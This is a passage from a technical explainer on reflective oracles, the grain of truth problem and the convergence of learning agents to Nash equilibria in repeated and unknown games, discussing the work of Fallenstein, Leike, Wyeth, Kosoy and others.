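Fallenstein and colleagues turn the resemblance into a theorem by constructing a game from a set of questions to the oracle. Each question has a player who chooses 1 or 0. The expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the machine in the question outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is $p$. In equilibrium, the player therefore chooses 1 when that probability is above $p$, chooses 0 when it is below $p$, and can randomize when it equals $p$, as the definition requires of the oracle.

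The construction needs extra players because a machine may ask the same question several times and each answer must be independent. Copies of the main players supply these answers. For each copy, an auxiliary player plays a variant of matching pennies that forces the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the original. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ oracle queries per machine, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, which gives five for the machine that asks one question twice. The set of questions must be finite, and its machines may ask only questions from the set. Nash's theorem is then enough to prove that a suitable oracle exists, and any algorithm that computes equilibria can find one. The full oracle must cover infinitely many questions and machines with no limit on their queries, so the general proof uses Fan's theorem.

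Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who choose their actions in a one-shot game by querying a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game arises from some reflective oracle.

### How the definition changed

The versions differ mainly in which outputs they allow and in what the oracle may do with missing probability.

| Version | Possible outputs | Input in the question | Answers where probability is missing |
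|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015 | 0 and 1 | no | not covered by the main definition; a single cutoff appears in the proof |
| Leike and colleagues, 2016 | 0 and 1 | yes | any answer at each threshold |
| Wyeth and colleagues | any finite alphabet | yes | one cutoff per symbol, adding up to 1 |

Because the machine takes an input, an oracle for single bits can handle endless sequences. An earlier formalism used questions about whole strings of output. The forum post *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* explains how to avoid such questions by giving the machine all the bits so far as input and having it output only the next one. Each question is then about the probability of a single bit given the history, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any longer string.

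The 2016 definition constrains the oracle less than the later one. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. For thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, the 2016 definition allows any answer, and the answers need not switch from 1 to 0 at a single point. If the oracle answers at random in this range, a binary search that starts at 0.5 can end above 0.5 on one run and below it on the next. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability as the average of the search's possible end points. Wyeth and colleagues require the answers to switch at a single point, so the search always ends at the same value. They call these step reflective oracles, and Kusum uses the same convention.

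With two outputs, the cutoff for 1 determines the cutoff for 0. With three or more, each symbol has its own cutoff, and nothing in the 2016 definition would make the cutoffs add up to 1. For a machine that never halts, the search for each of three symbols could end at 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Requiring the cutoffs to add up to 1 excludes this, and the existence proof meets that requirement by allowing only proper distributions in the eval list.

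An alphabet of several symbols also makes agents easier to describe. Two bits can encode three actions, but one of the four combinations then matches no action, and an oracle that completes the machine's output distribution bit by bit might assign probability to that combination.

Agents add another complication, because policies output actions while environments output percepts. Suppose an environment outputs "reward" with probability 0.6, outputs "no reward" with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. If the oracle used one alphabet for both actions and percepts, it could assign the missing 0.1 to the action "pull the left lever", which is not a percept. Separate oracles for actions and percepts would not solve this, because a policy may query an oracle about an environment that contains other policies, so each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that use the other.

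Wyeth and colleagues keep a single oracle and divide its alphabet into types. The cutoffs must add up to 1 within each type, and the symbol named in a question determines which type the oracle uses. An output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt, so its probability is shared among the symbols of the right type. Eval now gives each machine one distribution per type, but the space of candidates is still compact and convex, so the existence proof needs almost no change. The types also allow each player in a game to have a different set of actions. The forum post announcing the work, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, lists larger alphabets and explicit types among the paper's additions. It describes much of the rest as spelling out definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper left implicit.

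## How do reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem?

A machine that queries a reflective oracle can compute the best response to other machines that query the same oracle, so a class of policies built on the oracle can contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues prove this and then apply Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem.

### The class of policies

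We fix one reflective oracle $O$ that every machine may query. A policy $\pi$ is reflective-oracle computable if some probabilistic Turing machine with access to $O$, given any history $h$, outputs each action $a$ with probability exactly $\pi(a\mid h)$. The class of all such policies, $\mathcal{P}^O$, includes every policy that an ordinary program can follow, for any choice of $O$.

A program can list every policy in the class, so a prior can give each one a positive weight. The program numbers all the machines $T_1, T_2, \dots$ Some of them run forever after certain histories, but the oracle's completion assigns the missing probability to actions, which turns each of these machines into a policy. Completion doesn't change a machine that always outputs an action, so the list includes every policy in the class. No program can list exactly the deterministic policies that ordinary programs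 can follow. If one could, another program could read the list, do the opposite of the $n$th policy at step $n$, and so follow a policy that isn't on the list.

### What each player faces

To each player, the game and the other players together form an environment. An algorithm takes machines for the game and the other players' policies and constructs a machine that estimates this environment's probabilities to any precision.

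The machine uses binary search with the oracle to find the probability of each of the other players' actions. The game may be only lower semicomputable, but its probabilities are estimable because they add up to 1. Suppose a move in the game has three possible outcomes, and the approximations from below have reached 0.50, 0.29 and 0.20. These add up to 0.99, so no true probability can exceed its approximation by more than 0.01.

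The machine then multiplies the probabilities along each possible course of the game, adds the products for courses that look the same to the player, and divides by the probability of what the player has seen so far. The player's own policy cancels out, so the result depends only on the game and the other players' policies.

### Choosing between equally good actions

The player now needs the action with the highest value, assuming optimal play afterwards. A machine can estimate this value by planning a finite number of steps ahead and ignoring later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first 66 steps carry more than 99.9% of the total weight, so the estimate is at most 0.001 too low.

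Estimates alone do not settle the choice. If one action is worth 0.41 and another 0.40, better estimates eventually separate them. If the two are exactly equal, the estimates never separate, and a machine that waits for a difference waits forever. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the oracle again. For two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, they construct a machine that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

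$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and outputs $\beta$ otherwise. The machine can produce exactly this probability although it only estimates the values, much as a program with the oracle can imitate another machine's randomness.

The player asks the oracle whether this machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability greater than 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. If $\alpha$ has value 0.41 and $\beta$ has value 0.40, the probability is 0.505, so the oracle must answer 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either answer or randomise. This does no harm because both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares each one in turn with the best so far.

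The resulting policy is optimal and belongs to $\mathcal{P}^O$. The policy that takes $\alpha$ at every tie is also optimal, and it is deterministic. But a machine with the oracle cannot in general tell a tie from a difference too small to have shown up yet. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies are typically not reflective-oracle computable.

### Players who know each other's policies

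These two results already give a Nash equilibrium in any game whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. Together they provide a procedure that takes descriptions of the game and of all the players' machines and returns a machine that plays player $i$'s best response. Since a machine can obtain its own description, one can write a machine for each player that applies the procedure to the whole set of machines, including itself, and then runs the machine the procedure returns. Every machine halts because the procedure only queries the oracle about the other players' machines and never runs them.

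Each player then plays a best response to the others' actual strategies after every history, including histories that the players never reach, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect. As with any single equilibrium, though, the players have nothing to learn.

### A policy that dominates the class

Wyeth and colleagues model players who do not know each other's policies by constructing a policy $\zeta$ that belongs to $\mathcal{P}^O$ and dominates every other member. A player who predicts another player with $\zeta$ therefore learns to predict any policy in the class.

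The natural candidate is a weighted average of the policies. If the weights are lower semicomputable and add up to 1, they are also estimable, and the average is in the class. A 2015 construction by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor covered estimable weights by rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and discards those that do not fit. Simplicity weights such as $2^{-K}$ are harder to handle because they add up to less than 1 and a machine can approximate them only from below. As with Solomonoff's prior, the estimates of the next action's probability may then rise or fall, so the usual sampling method fails. Completion by the oracle does not help here, because it applies only to the output of a machine, and nobody has yet found a machine that samples from this average.

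The solution is a machine $Q$ that uses its own probabilities as the denominator. After a history $h$ with past actions $a_{<t}$ and past percepts $e_{<t}$, $Q$ does the following:

1. It obtains its own description.
2. With the oracle, it estimates $\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$, the probability that its own completed version gives to the past actions, given the past percepts.
3. It outputs each action $a$ with probability

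$$\lambda_Q(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}w_\pi\,\frac{\pi(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

where $w_\pi$ is the weight of $\pi$. The denominator is now estimable to any precision, so $Q$ can approximate the whole sum from below and sample from it. $Q$ runs forever with whatever probability is missing, and the oracle completes it. The completed version is $\zeta$.

There is no vicious circle, because the denominator concerns only earlier steps and $Q$ finds it by querying the oracle about itself, without ever running a copy of itself. Dominance follows from cancellation. Completion never lowers a probability, so

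$$\zeta(a_{\le t}\,\|\,e_{\le t})\;\ge\;\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\lambda_Q(a_t\mid h)\;=\;\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(a_{\le t}\,\|\,e_{\le t})\;\ge\;w_\pi\,\pi(a_{\le t}\,\|\,e_{\le t})$$

Suppose the list had only two policies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "always tails" with weight 1/4. At the first step, $Q$ outputs heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. Suppose the oracle assigns the missing 1/4 to heads, so that $\zeta$ shows heads with probability 3/4. After heads, $Q$ outputs heads again with probability $(1/2)/(3/4)=2/3$. If the oracle assigns the remaining 1/3 to tails, two heads in a row have probability $3/4\times2/3=1/2$, the weight of "always heads". The oracle's choices can make the probability of a run of heads higher than 1/2, but never lower.

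When the weights do not sum to 1, $\zeta$ may not be a strict weighted average of policies, but the convergence proof requires only dominance.

### Convergence in a known repeated game

Suppose each player uses $\zeta$ to predict each of the other players independently, and plays an optimal response. The player's imagined environment consists of the game and copies of $\zeta$, so its probabilities are estimable with the oracle, and the player's optimal response is in $\mathcal{P}^O$. The other players' policies are in $\mathcal{P}^O$ for the same reason. Since $\zeta$ dominates every policy in $\mathcal{P}^O$, it dominates theirs, and the grain of truth property holds.

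Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also requires that all players see each other's actions. Under this condition, Wyeth and colleagues prove a convergence result for computable infinitely repeated games in which every player predicts the others with $\zeta$ and plays an optimal response that is reflective-oracle computable. For every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, there is a time $t_\varepsilon$ from which the players play $\varepsilon$-like an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

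The phrase "$\varepsilon$-like" is Kalai and Lehrer's. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over the future of the game, given the history so far, and let $\mu'$ be the distribution that an equilibrium would produce. There must be a set of futures to which both give a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, and every event $A$ inside that set must satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu'(A)\le\mu(A)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mu'(A)$$

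The players do not need to assume that the others are rational, and they have no reason to play an equilibrium at the start. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who has noticed that the opponent usually chooses rock. This player sensibly chooses paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option with probability 1/3. The theorem concerns the players' eventual behavior and gives no bound on $t_\varepsilon$.

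### Why Bayesian players end up tossing coins

In matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, the only equilibrium of a single round has both players show heads with probability 1/2. But a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, because it always has a deterministic best response to its beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that such players still converge to approximately 50/50 play if they discount the future steeply enough.

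The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the next reward. Player 1 forecasts the probability that player 2 shows heads, then shows heads if the forecast is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. Player 2 shows the side it thinks player 1 is less likely to show.

Suppose first that both players act deterministically, and that $\zeta$ dominates each player's actual policy with a constant of $2^{-20}$. Each loss is a wrong prediction, so by the halving argument that limits the errors of Solomonoff's predictor, each player can lose at most 20 times. One player loses in each round, so they cannot both act deterministically for more than 40 rounds.

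Now suppose they have played long enough that each forecast is within 0.01 of the truth. If player 1's forecast of heads is above 1/2, player 1 is certain to show heads. Player 2's forecast of heads is then at least 0.99, so player 2 is certain to show tails. But then player 1's forecast of heads is at most 0.01, a contradiction. The same argument rules out a forecast below 1/2, and any forecast by player 2 other than 1/2. Both forecasts must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the true probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

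It may seem a miracle that a forecast based on infinitely many hypotheses lands exactly on 1/2. It can do so because the opponent is one of the hypotheses. At a tie, the oracle's answer decides player 2's move, and the probability of that answer is part of player 1's forecast. Say player 1 gives weight 0.9 to player 2's actual policy, and its other hypotheses predict heads with probability 0.45 on average. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.5056, the forecast is

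$$0.9\times0.5056+0.1\times0.45=0.5$$

Any other probability would make the forecast differ from 1/2, so player 1's action would be certain. Player 2 would then no longer be indifferent, so its action would be certain too, which leads back to the contradiction. The oracle has to be consistent with all the machines at once, so it must randomize its answers with the probability that keeps both players indifferent.

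Early in the game the players can still behave predictably. If player 1 gives player 2's policy a weight of 0.05, and the other hypotheses predict heads with probability 0.6, then player 1's forecast of heads lies between 0.57 and 0.62 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 shows heads for certain.

### Nachbar's four conditions

The class has to be reconciled with results that seemed to rule it out. As Wyeth and colleagues present them, John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 concern repeated games in which no action is weakly dominant (at least as good as every other action, whatever the opponent does). They also assume that the reward a player can guarantee with one fixed action is below its minmax reward, the lowest to which an opponent can hold a player who responds well. Matching pennies is such a game, since any fixed side can lose every time. No class of policies for such games satisfies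 all four of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity:** there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that every randomised policy $\pi$ in the class has a deterministic companion $\pi'$ in the class that only ever takes actions to which $\pi$ gives a probability above $\varepsilon$.
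- **Consistency:** each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows how they conflict. Suppose player 1 uses a policy $\pi$ that is an $\varepsilon$-best response to what it has learned. By purity, $\pi$ has a deterministic companion $\pi'$. By caution and symmetry, player 2 may use the policy that always shows the opposite side to $\pi'$. Because this opponent is deterministic, a best response wins every round once player 1 has learned to predict it. But in every round $\pi$ makes the same move as $\pi'$ with probability above $\varepsilon$, and loses when it does, so it falls short of the best response by more than $\varepsilon$.

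$\mathcal{P}^O$ satisfies every condition except purity. Wyeth and colleagues show that purity fails by constructing a policy that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and goes through a list of all machines. At step $t$ it asks the oracle whether machine $T_t$ would take action 1 with probability greater than 1/2 after the current history, and then does the opposite. If $T_t$ is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the policy is certain to differ from $T_t$ at step $t$. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one takes an action at some step to which this policy gives probability zero, and therefore cannot be its companion.

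The policy is also on the list, say as $T_k$. At step $k$ it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer, like the contradictory machine in the oracle's definition, so it must take each of its two actions with probability 1/2. If the policies were ordinary deterministic programs, the same construction would give a contradiction, so no such list could contain them all. A class built on a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by including policies that have to randomise.

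### Randomly perturbed payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, raise a different objection, which targets the exact ties. They prove that in some games where players are uncertain about one another's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies, and player 1 now gets, say, 1.013 instead of 1 for matching on heads. Player 1 is then indifferent only if it forecasts heads with probability exactly $1/2.013$, or about 0.4968. A learning rule fixed in advance can produce only countably many forecasts, because there are only countably many finite histories. The probability that any of these forecasts makes the player exactly indifferent is zero.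 So with probability 1, a player who cares only about the next reward never randomises, and deterministic players in this game cannot both predict each other.

This creates a feedback loop in which one player's forecast changes that player's behaviour, the opponent notices and changes in turn, and the forecast becomes wrong. Foster and Young find that, for a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one.

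Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem does not cover games with arbitrary real payoffs, because their class is countable and every policy in it has positive prior weight. They also argue that Foster and Young's reasoning fails in the reflective-oracle setting, because the oracle determines how to complete machines that sometimes run forever. This gives it enough influence over the exact values in the mixture to make two actions equally good.

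The replies do show that the two theorems are compatible. The restriction to computable payoffs is also less restrictive than it sounds. If someone draws the payoffs from a grid of a million decimal numbers, the convergence theorem covers every possible draw, even though neither player knows the other's payoffs. The forecasts can reach each new threshold because, as already explained, they include the opponent's own randomised answers. This works even if no machine in the mixture ever runs forever, so the second reply could have been given stronger support.

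The replies answer the wider concern less well. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are computable with probability zero, so in Foster and Young's terms the theorem covers almost no games. Wyeth and colleagues show that any given probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could choose an oracle to suit the payoffs after drawing them. But the mixture $\zeta$ depends on the oracle, so the learning rule would also be chosen after the payoffs, whereas Foster and Young fix it beforehand. More importantly, ordinary learners have nothing that adjusts an opponent's probabilities until a forecast is exactly right, so Foster and Young's feedback loop remains the better guide to what happens to them near a tie.

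### What the 2016 paper had already shown

Most of these ideas appeared in a more condensed form in the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues. They worked with a class of environments, whereas Wyeth and colleagues work with policies. They proved that a Bayesian mixture over all reflective-oracle-computable environments is in the class, and that so is an optimal policy for any environment in it. A Bayesian agent over this class therefore has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents. They also stated the equilibrium result for players who know each other's policies, and the proof is in Leike's thesis.

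For Bayesian players who learn in a repeated game, they wrote only that Kalai and Lehrer's result "immediately implies" convergence. Wyeth and colleagues object that this came with neither a proof nor an explicit class of policies, and they supply both, including the machine $Q$ for policies. They also correct the claim that every player has to know the others are Bayesian, which Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not require.

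The conclusion changed too. The 2016 paper claims that each player's policy eventually becomes an $\varepsilon$-best response, but the later theorem claims only that play comes to resemble an equilibrium. The difference matters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs and discount used earlier, where cooperating forever is worth 6 to each player and defecting forever is worth 2. Suppose both players defect, and player 1 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a single cooperative move would persuade player 2 to cooperate from then on. Trying it earns nothing in the first step and has an expected total of

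$$0+0.9\times(0.05\times6+0.95\times2)=1.98$$

against 2 for continuing to defect, so player 1 never tries. If player 2 would in fact have responded, trying would have been worth 5.4. Player 1's policy is then far from a best response to player 2's, and stays that way forever, because mutual defection teaches it nothing about what would follow cooperation. Yet the play itself is exactly what two players who always defect would produce, and that is a Nash equilibrium. So Kalai and Lehrer's theorem supports only the later, more cautious wording.

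The 2016 paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. The longer version had not been published in a journal when its authors announced it, and the only erratum they listed removes a stray phrase from a proof in the appendix.

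## What happens when the agents do not know the game?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers players who know their own payoffs and see every move the others make. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues also treat a harder case, in which each player receives only its own observations and rewards and does not know the rules, how many other players there are, or whether there are any. The game can also be a single endless one in which no situation recurs, rather than a series of repeated rounds.

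### A prior over whole environments

A player that does not know the game needs hypotheses about everything around it, so it starts with a prior over $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$, the class of reflective-oracle computable environments. The class has one environment for each probabilistic Turing machine that may query the oracle $O$. The machine reads the history and the latest action and outputs the next percept. The typed oracle completes percepts as well as actions by distributing any missing probability, so every machine yields a proper environment, and a program can list the whole class. The class includes every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can estimate.

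If the game and the other players' policies are computable with the oracle, together they form one environment in this class. The player's hypotheses do not separate opponents from the rest of the world, so a program in which two opponents collude also gets positive weight. Players in the repeated-game theorem cannot suspect such collusion, because they predict each opponent separately.

A Bayesian player with such a prior has a grain of truth, and its predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate, but it can still play badly forever.

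### Two dogmatic players

Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, where neither player knows the game or that there is another player. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins when the coins match, so it wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins the other. If the other's play stayed the same, player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

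Some priors keep both players on these policies. When the two policies play each other, an ordinary universal mixture can estimate the value of each throughout the game. The estimates are always positive and settle near 2/3 and 1/3, so some $\varepsilon > 0$ lies below all of them. A dogmatic prior built with this $\varepsilon$ then keeps each player on its policy permanently.

This play is not close to any equilibrium. A player who tosses a fair coin in each round wins half the time on average whatever the opponent does, so every equilibrium gives player 2 at least 1/2, and here it gets about 1/3. A player who knew the rules would know it could get 1/2 this way and would not accept 1/3. Player 2 doesn't know the rules, so it can't count on 1/2 from tossing a coin, because as far as it knows a single tails could end its rewards permanently. Leike and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove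 a meaningful convergence result for Bayesian players in unknown games without further assumptions about the prior.

### Convergence for players who keep exploring

The positive result replaces Bayesian players with asymptotically optimal ones, whose value converges to that of an agent who knows the environment. Player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ is an $\varepsilon$-best response after a history $h$ if

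$$V^*_{\sigma_i}(h)-V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h)<\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the environment that the game and the other players form for player $i$. Suppose that the game and all the policies are computable with the oracle, and that every policy is asymptotically optimal in mean over $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every player, the probability that the player's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1 as time passes.

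The proof is short. Each player's true environment $\sigma_i$ is in the class, so the expected gap between the player's value and the best possible value in $\sigma_i$ goes to zero. The gap is never negative, so the probability that it is at least $\varepsilon$ is at most the expected gap divided by $\varepsilon$. For example, if each player's expected gap has fallen to 0.001, each fails to play a 0.05-best response with probability at most 2 per cent. With ten players, all of them play 0.05-best responses at that moment with probability at least 80 per cent, and this probability tends to 1 over time.

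The difficulty of learning about other learners arises only in the first step of this argument, where the other players' policies must be computable with the same oracle that defines the hypotheses. Applying the theorem therefore requires a policy that is both asymptotically optimal over the class and computable with that oracle.

### Thompson sampling without a memory

Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, is asymptotically optimal in mean over any countable class that contains the true environment. That leaves its computability. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history, but the drawn hypothesis is private and does not appear in the history. Wyeth and colleagues therefore rewrite the policy so that it works out from its own past actions which hypothesis it has probably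 drawn. If the current block of steps began at step $t'$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\pi_{TS}(a\mid h)=\sum_{\rho} w(\rho\mid h_{<t'})\,\frac{\pi^*_\rho(a_{t':t-1})}{\pi_{TS}(a_{t':t-1})}\,\pi^*_\rho(a\mid h)$$

where $w(\rho\mid h_{<t'})$ is the weight of hypothesis $\rho$ at the start of the block, $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy for it, and the fraction compares how probable $\pi^*_\rho$ and $\pi_{TS}$ made the actions taken since then.

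Take two hypotheses with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The best policy for the first always goes left, and the best policy for the second is indifferent and tosses a fair coin. If the agent has gone left once in this block, the first hypothesis accounts for 0.8 of that action's probability and the second for 0.1. The chance that the agent goes left again is

$$\frac{0.8\times1+0.1\times0.5}{0.9}\approx0.94$$

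If the agent went right instead, it must have drawn the second hypothesis, so it tosses a fair coin again. A machine with the oracle can estimate everything in the formula, including the best policies, as long as it can estimate the prior weights. The block length can be approximate, because the proof of asymptotic optimality only requires the neglected share of the discount weight to be positive and shrink to zero.

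### Weights that have to add up to 1

Wyeth and colleagues prove that this policy is computable with the oracle if the prior weights are estimable and add up to 1. AIXI's simplicity weights $2^{-K}$ meet neither requirement.

Suppose the weights add up to 0.6. An agent that draws a hypothesis with these probabilities draws nothing with probability 0.4, in which case its machine runs forever without choosing an action. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would mean dividing by their total, which is known only from below. If the machine has found weight 0.3 for one hypothesis and 0.5 for all of them, the rescaled weight of that hypothesis is 0.6. If it then finds another 0.1 for other hypotheses, the rescaled weight drops to 0.5, but a sampling machine that has already committed probability 0.6 to the hypothesis can't lower that probability.

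The 2016 paper calls the shortfall unimportant, which is true for a Bayesian mixture because the oracle can complete it. Thompson sampling, however, needs the separate weights, which a completed mixture does not supply. Wyeth and colleagues consider having the oracle complete each weight separately, using a machine that outputs 1 with probability equal to the weight and otherwise runs forever. But if the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the oracle may raise either to anything up to 1, so they could add up to as much as 2. Whether the oracle can be made to complete the weights consistently is unresolved.

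A prior can meet the condition and still favour simplicity. For example, one can give each machine description of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}/(n(n+1))$. There are $2^n$ descriptions of that length, so together they get $1/(n(n+1))$, and the total over all lengths is exactly 1. (A string that describes no valid machine can stand for one that runs forever, which the oracle completes.) These weights are easy to compute. A hypothesis with a 500-bit description gets about 250,000 times less weight than $2^{-500}$, which is like adding 18 bits to its description. The list also includes short programs that unpack a longer description and run it, so hypotheses that compress well keep most of their advantage. Players with a close substitute for AIXI's prior therefore already converge, and the open question concerns the exact prior that defines AIXI.

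### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Thompson sampling has no known rate even for a single agent, and the relevant weight here is that of a hypothesis describing the game and all the other players at once. As with a single agent, convergence in mean also allows a player to keep lapsing forever. If a player's chance of falling short at step $t$ were $1/t$, independently at each step, it would lapse about 14 times in the first million steps and would never stop lapsing. By contrast, for players who know the repeated game they are playing, the earlier theorem gives a time after which play stays close to equilibrium play.

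Traps are worse with several players, because one player's experiment can harm everyone. Suppose a button ends all rewards for everyone, and each player gives 1 per cent weight to the hypothesis that pressing it yields a high reward. The players cannot refute this hypothesis until somebody presses the button. A single Thompson sampler has about a 39 per cent chance of pressing it within 50 blocks, and with ten players the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. Every policy then gets zero reward, so every policy is an exact best response and the players are in a Nash equilibrium. A Bayesian player who thought the button was probably fatal would have left it alone, but the same caution keeps the dogmatic players from exploring.

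Even without traps, the agents may reach a poor equilibrium. Leike points out in his thesis that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

### Kosoy's two proposals

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy regards the result for Thompson samplers as significant progress, but she thinks agents should be able to reach a stronger kind of equilibrium with exploration that sacrifices less reward.

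A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Economists often use the example of a firm that keeps a rival out of its market by threatening a price war. Suppose the rival earns 0.5 elsewhere, 0.7 if the two share the market and 0 in a war, while the firm earns 0.5 from sharing and 0 from a war. If the firm's policy is to fight, the rival does best to stay out, and the firm loses nothing by having that policy because it never has to fight. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the threat by requiring the firm's policy to be a best response even if the rival enters. Kosoy suggests aiming for subgame-perfect equilibria and even for proper equilibria, in which players occasionally make mistakes, but make those that reduce their own payoff more much less often than those that reduce it less.

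Her second complaint is that Thompson sampling sacrifices many effective horizons before it converges. In the earlier example with two buttons, the agent needed about 20 blocks on average to try the better one. Each block uses up 99 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so at the start the agent gives rewards after 20 blocks only about $10^{-40}$ of the total weight, and converging that late is worth almost nothing to it. She expects milder exploration to be enough under some assumptions, which she does not specify.

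The two aims conflict. Leike and colleagues call the weaker equilibrium unavoidable in an unknown game, because players cannot learn about parts of the game that they never enter. If players often made deliberate mistakes, they would enter more of those parts, but they would also explore more and fall into more traps. In a game that never repeats a situation, such mistakes help only if what a player learns on one branch also holds on others. Subgame-perfect play therefore seems to need some assumption about the game's structure, and the class of all oracle-computable games provides none.

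Nobody seems to have carried out either proposal. Leike and colleagues had already constructed a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it requires players to know the game and one another's policies. Wyeth and colleagues repeat the 2016 convergence theorem for unknown games, with the same weak equilibrium, and do not suggest either proposal for future work. Their theorem holds for any asymptotically optimal policy that the oracle can compute, so a policy such as Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, might replace Thompson sampling. Someone would first have to show that Inq is computable with the oracle, and Inq also tries everything again and again.

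*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead uses Bayesian players who predict their own actions along with everything else. They converge to what it calls subjective embedded equilibria, in which each player's policy is a best response to that player's own beliefs. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. The two dogmatic players in matching pennies also respond optimally to their own beliefs.

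Kosoy's own remedy was to use incomplete models as hypotheses. An incomplete model constrains some features of the world and assigns no probabilities to the rest, so a player could learn a regularity in an opponent's behaviour without being able to model the opponent fully. Kusum has applied this idea to prediction with reflective oracles. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's ordinary prior can fail to learn this pattern when the odd bits are chosen against its forecasts. Kusum proves that the reflective version learns it. More generally, if a computable rule confines the probability of the next bit to some interval, the predictor's forecasts approach that interval with probability 1. If the length of the rule's description plus a fixed constant is 200 bits, the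 expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 6,900, however long the sequence.

Kusum's predictor takes no actions. Kosoy wanted an agent that holds such models and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the agent could lose compared with the policy that would have been best. She hoped such agents would converge to Nash equilibria under some assumptions about the game, but Kusum's theorems do not address whether they would.

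## Must all the agents share one oracle, and what does the choice of oracle decide?

All the convergence theorems, for both known and unknown games, assume that every player queries the same reflective oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because the definition doesn't fix how an oracle answers at exact ties or how it completes programs that run forever.

The proofs need a shared oracle for two reasons. First, player 1's hypotheses are machines that query player 1's oracle, and player 2's actual policy has to be among them. Second, player 1's oracle is reliable only about machines that query it. If player 2's program queries a different oracle, player 1 learns what the program would do with player 1's oracle, which may differ from what it actually does.

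### A coordination game

Two friends who cannot contact each other must each go to the café or the park. If both choose the café, each gets a reward of 1. If both choose the park, each gets 0.6, and if they miss each other, both get 0. Suppose friend 2 goes to the café with probability $s$. For friend 1, the café is worth $s$ and the park $0.6(1-s)$. As in the construction of Fallenstein and colleagues, friend 1 asks the oracle about a machine that outputs "café" with probability

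$$\frac{s-0.6(1-s)+1}{2}=0.2+0.8s$$

and goes to the café if the oracle says that this is more than 1/2. Friend 2 does the same. The probability exceeds 1/2 when $s$ is above 0.375, so three kinds of oracle are consistent.

| The oracle sends each friend to the café | Machine's probability of "café" | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 1 |
| never | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| with probability 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

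No reflective oracle always sends friend 1 to the café and friend 2 to the park, because its answers about both would then be wrong. The three oracles correspond to the three Nash equilibria of the game. The friends reason the same way in each case, and the oracle alone determines which equilibrium they play. If friend 1 used an oracle of the first kind and friend 2 one of the second kind, each would be certain of meeting the other, but both would get 0.

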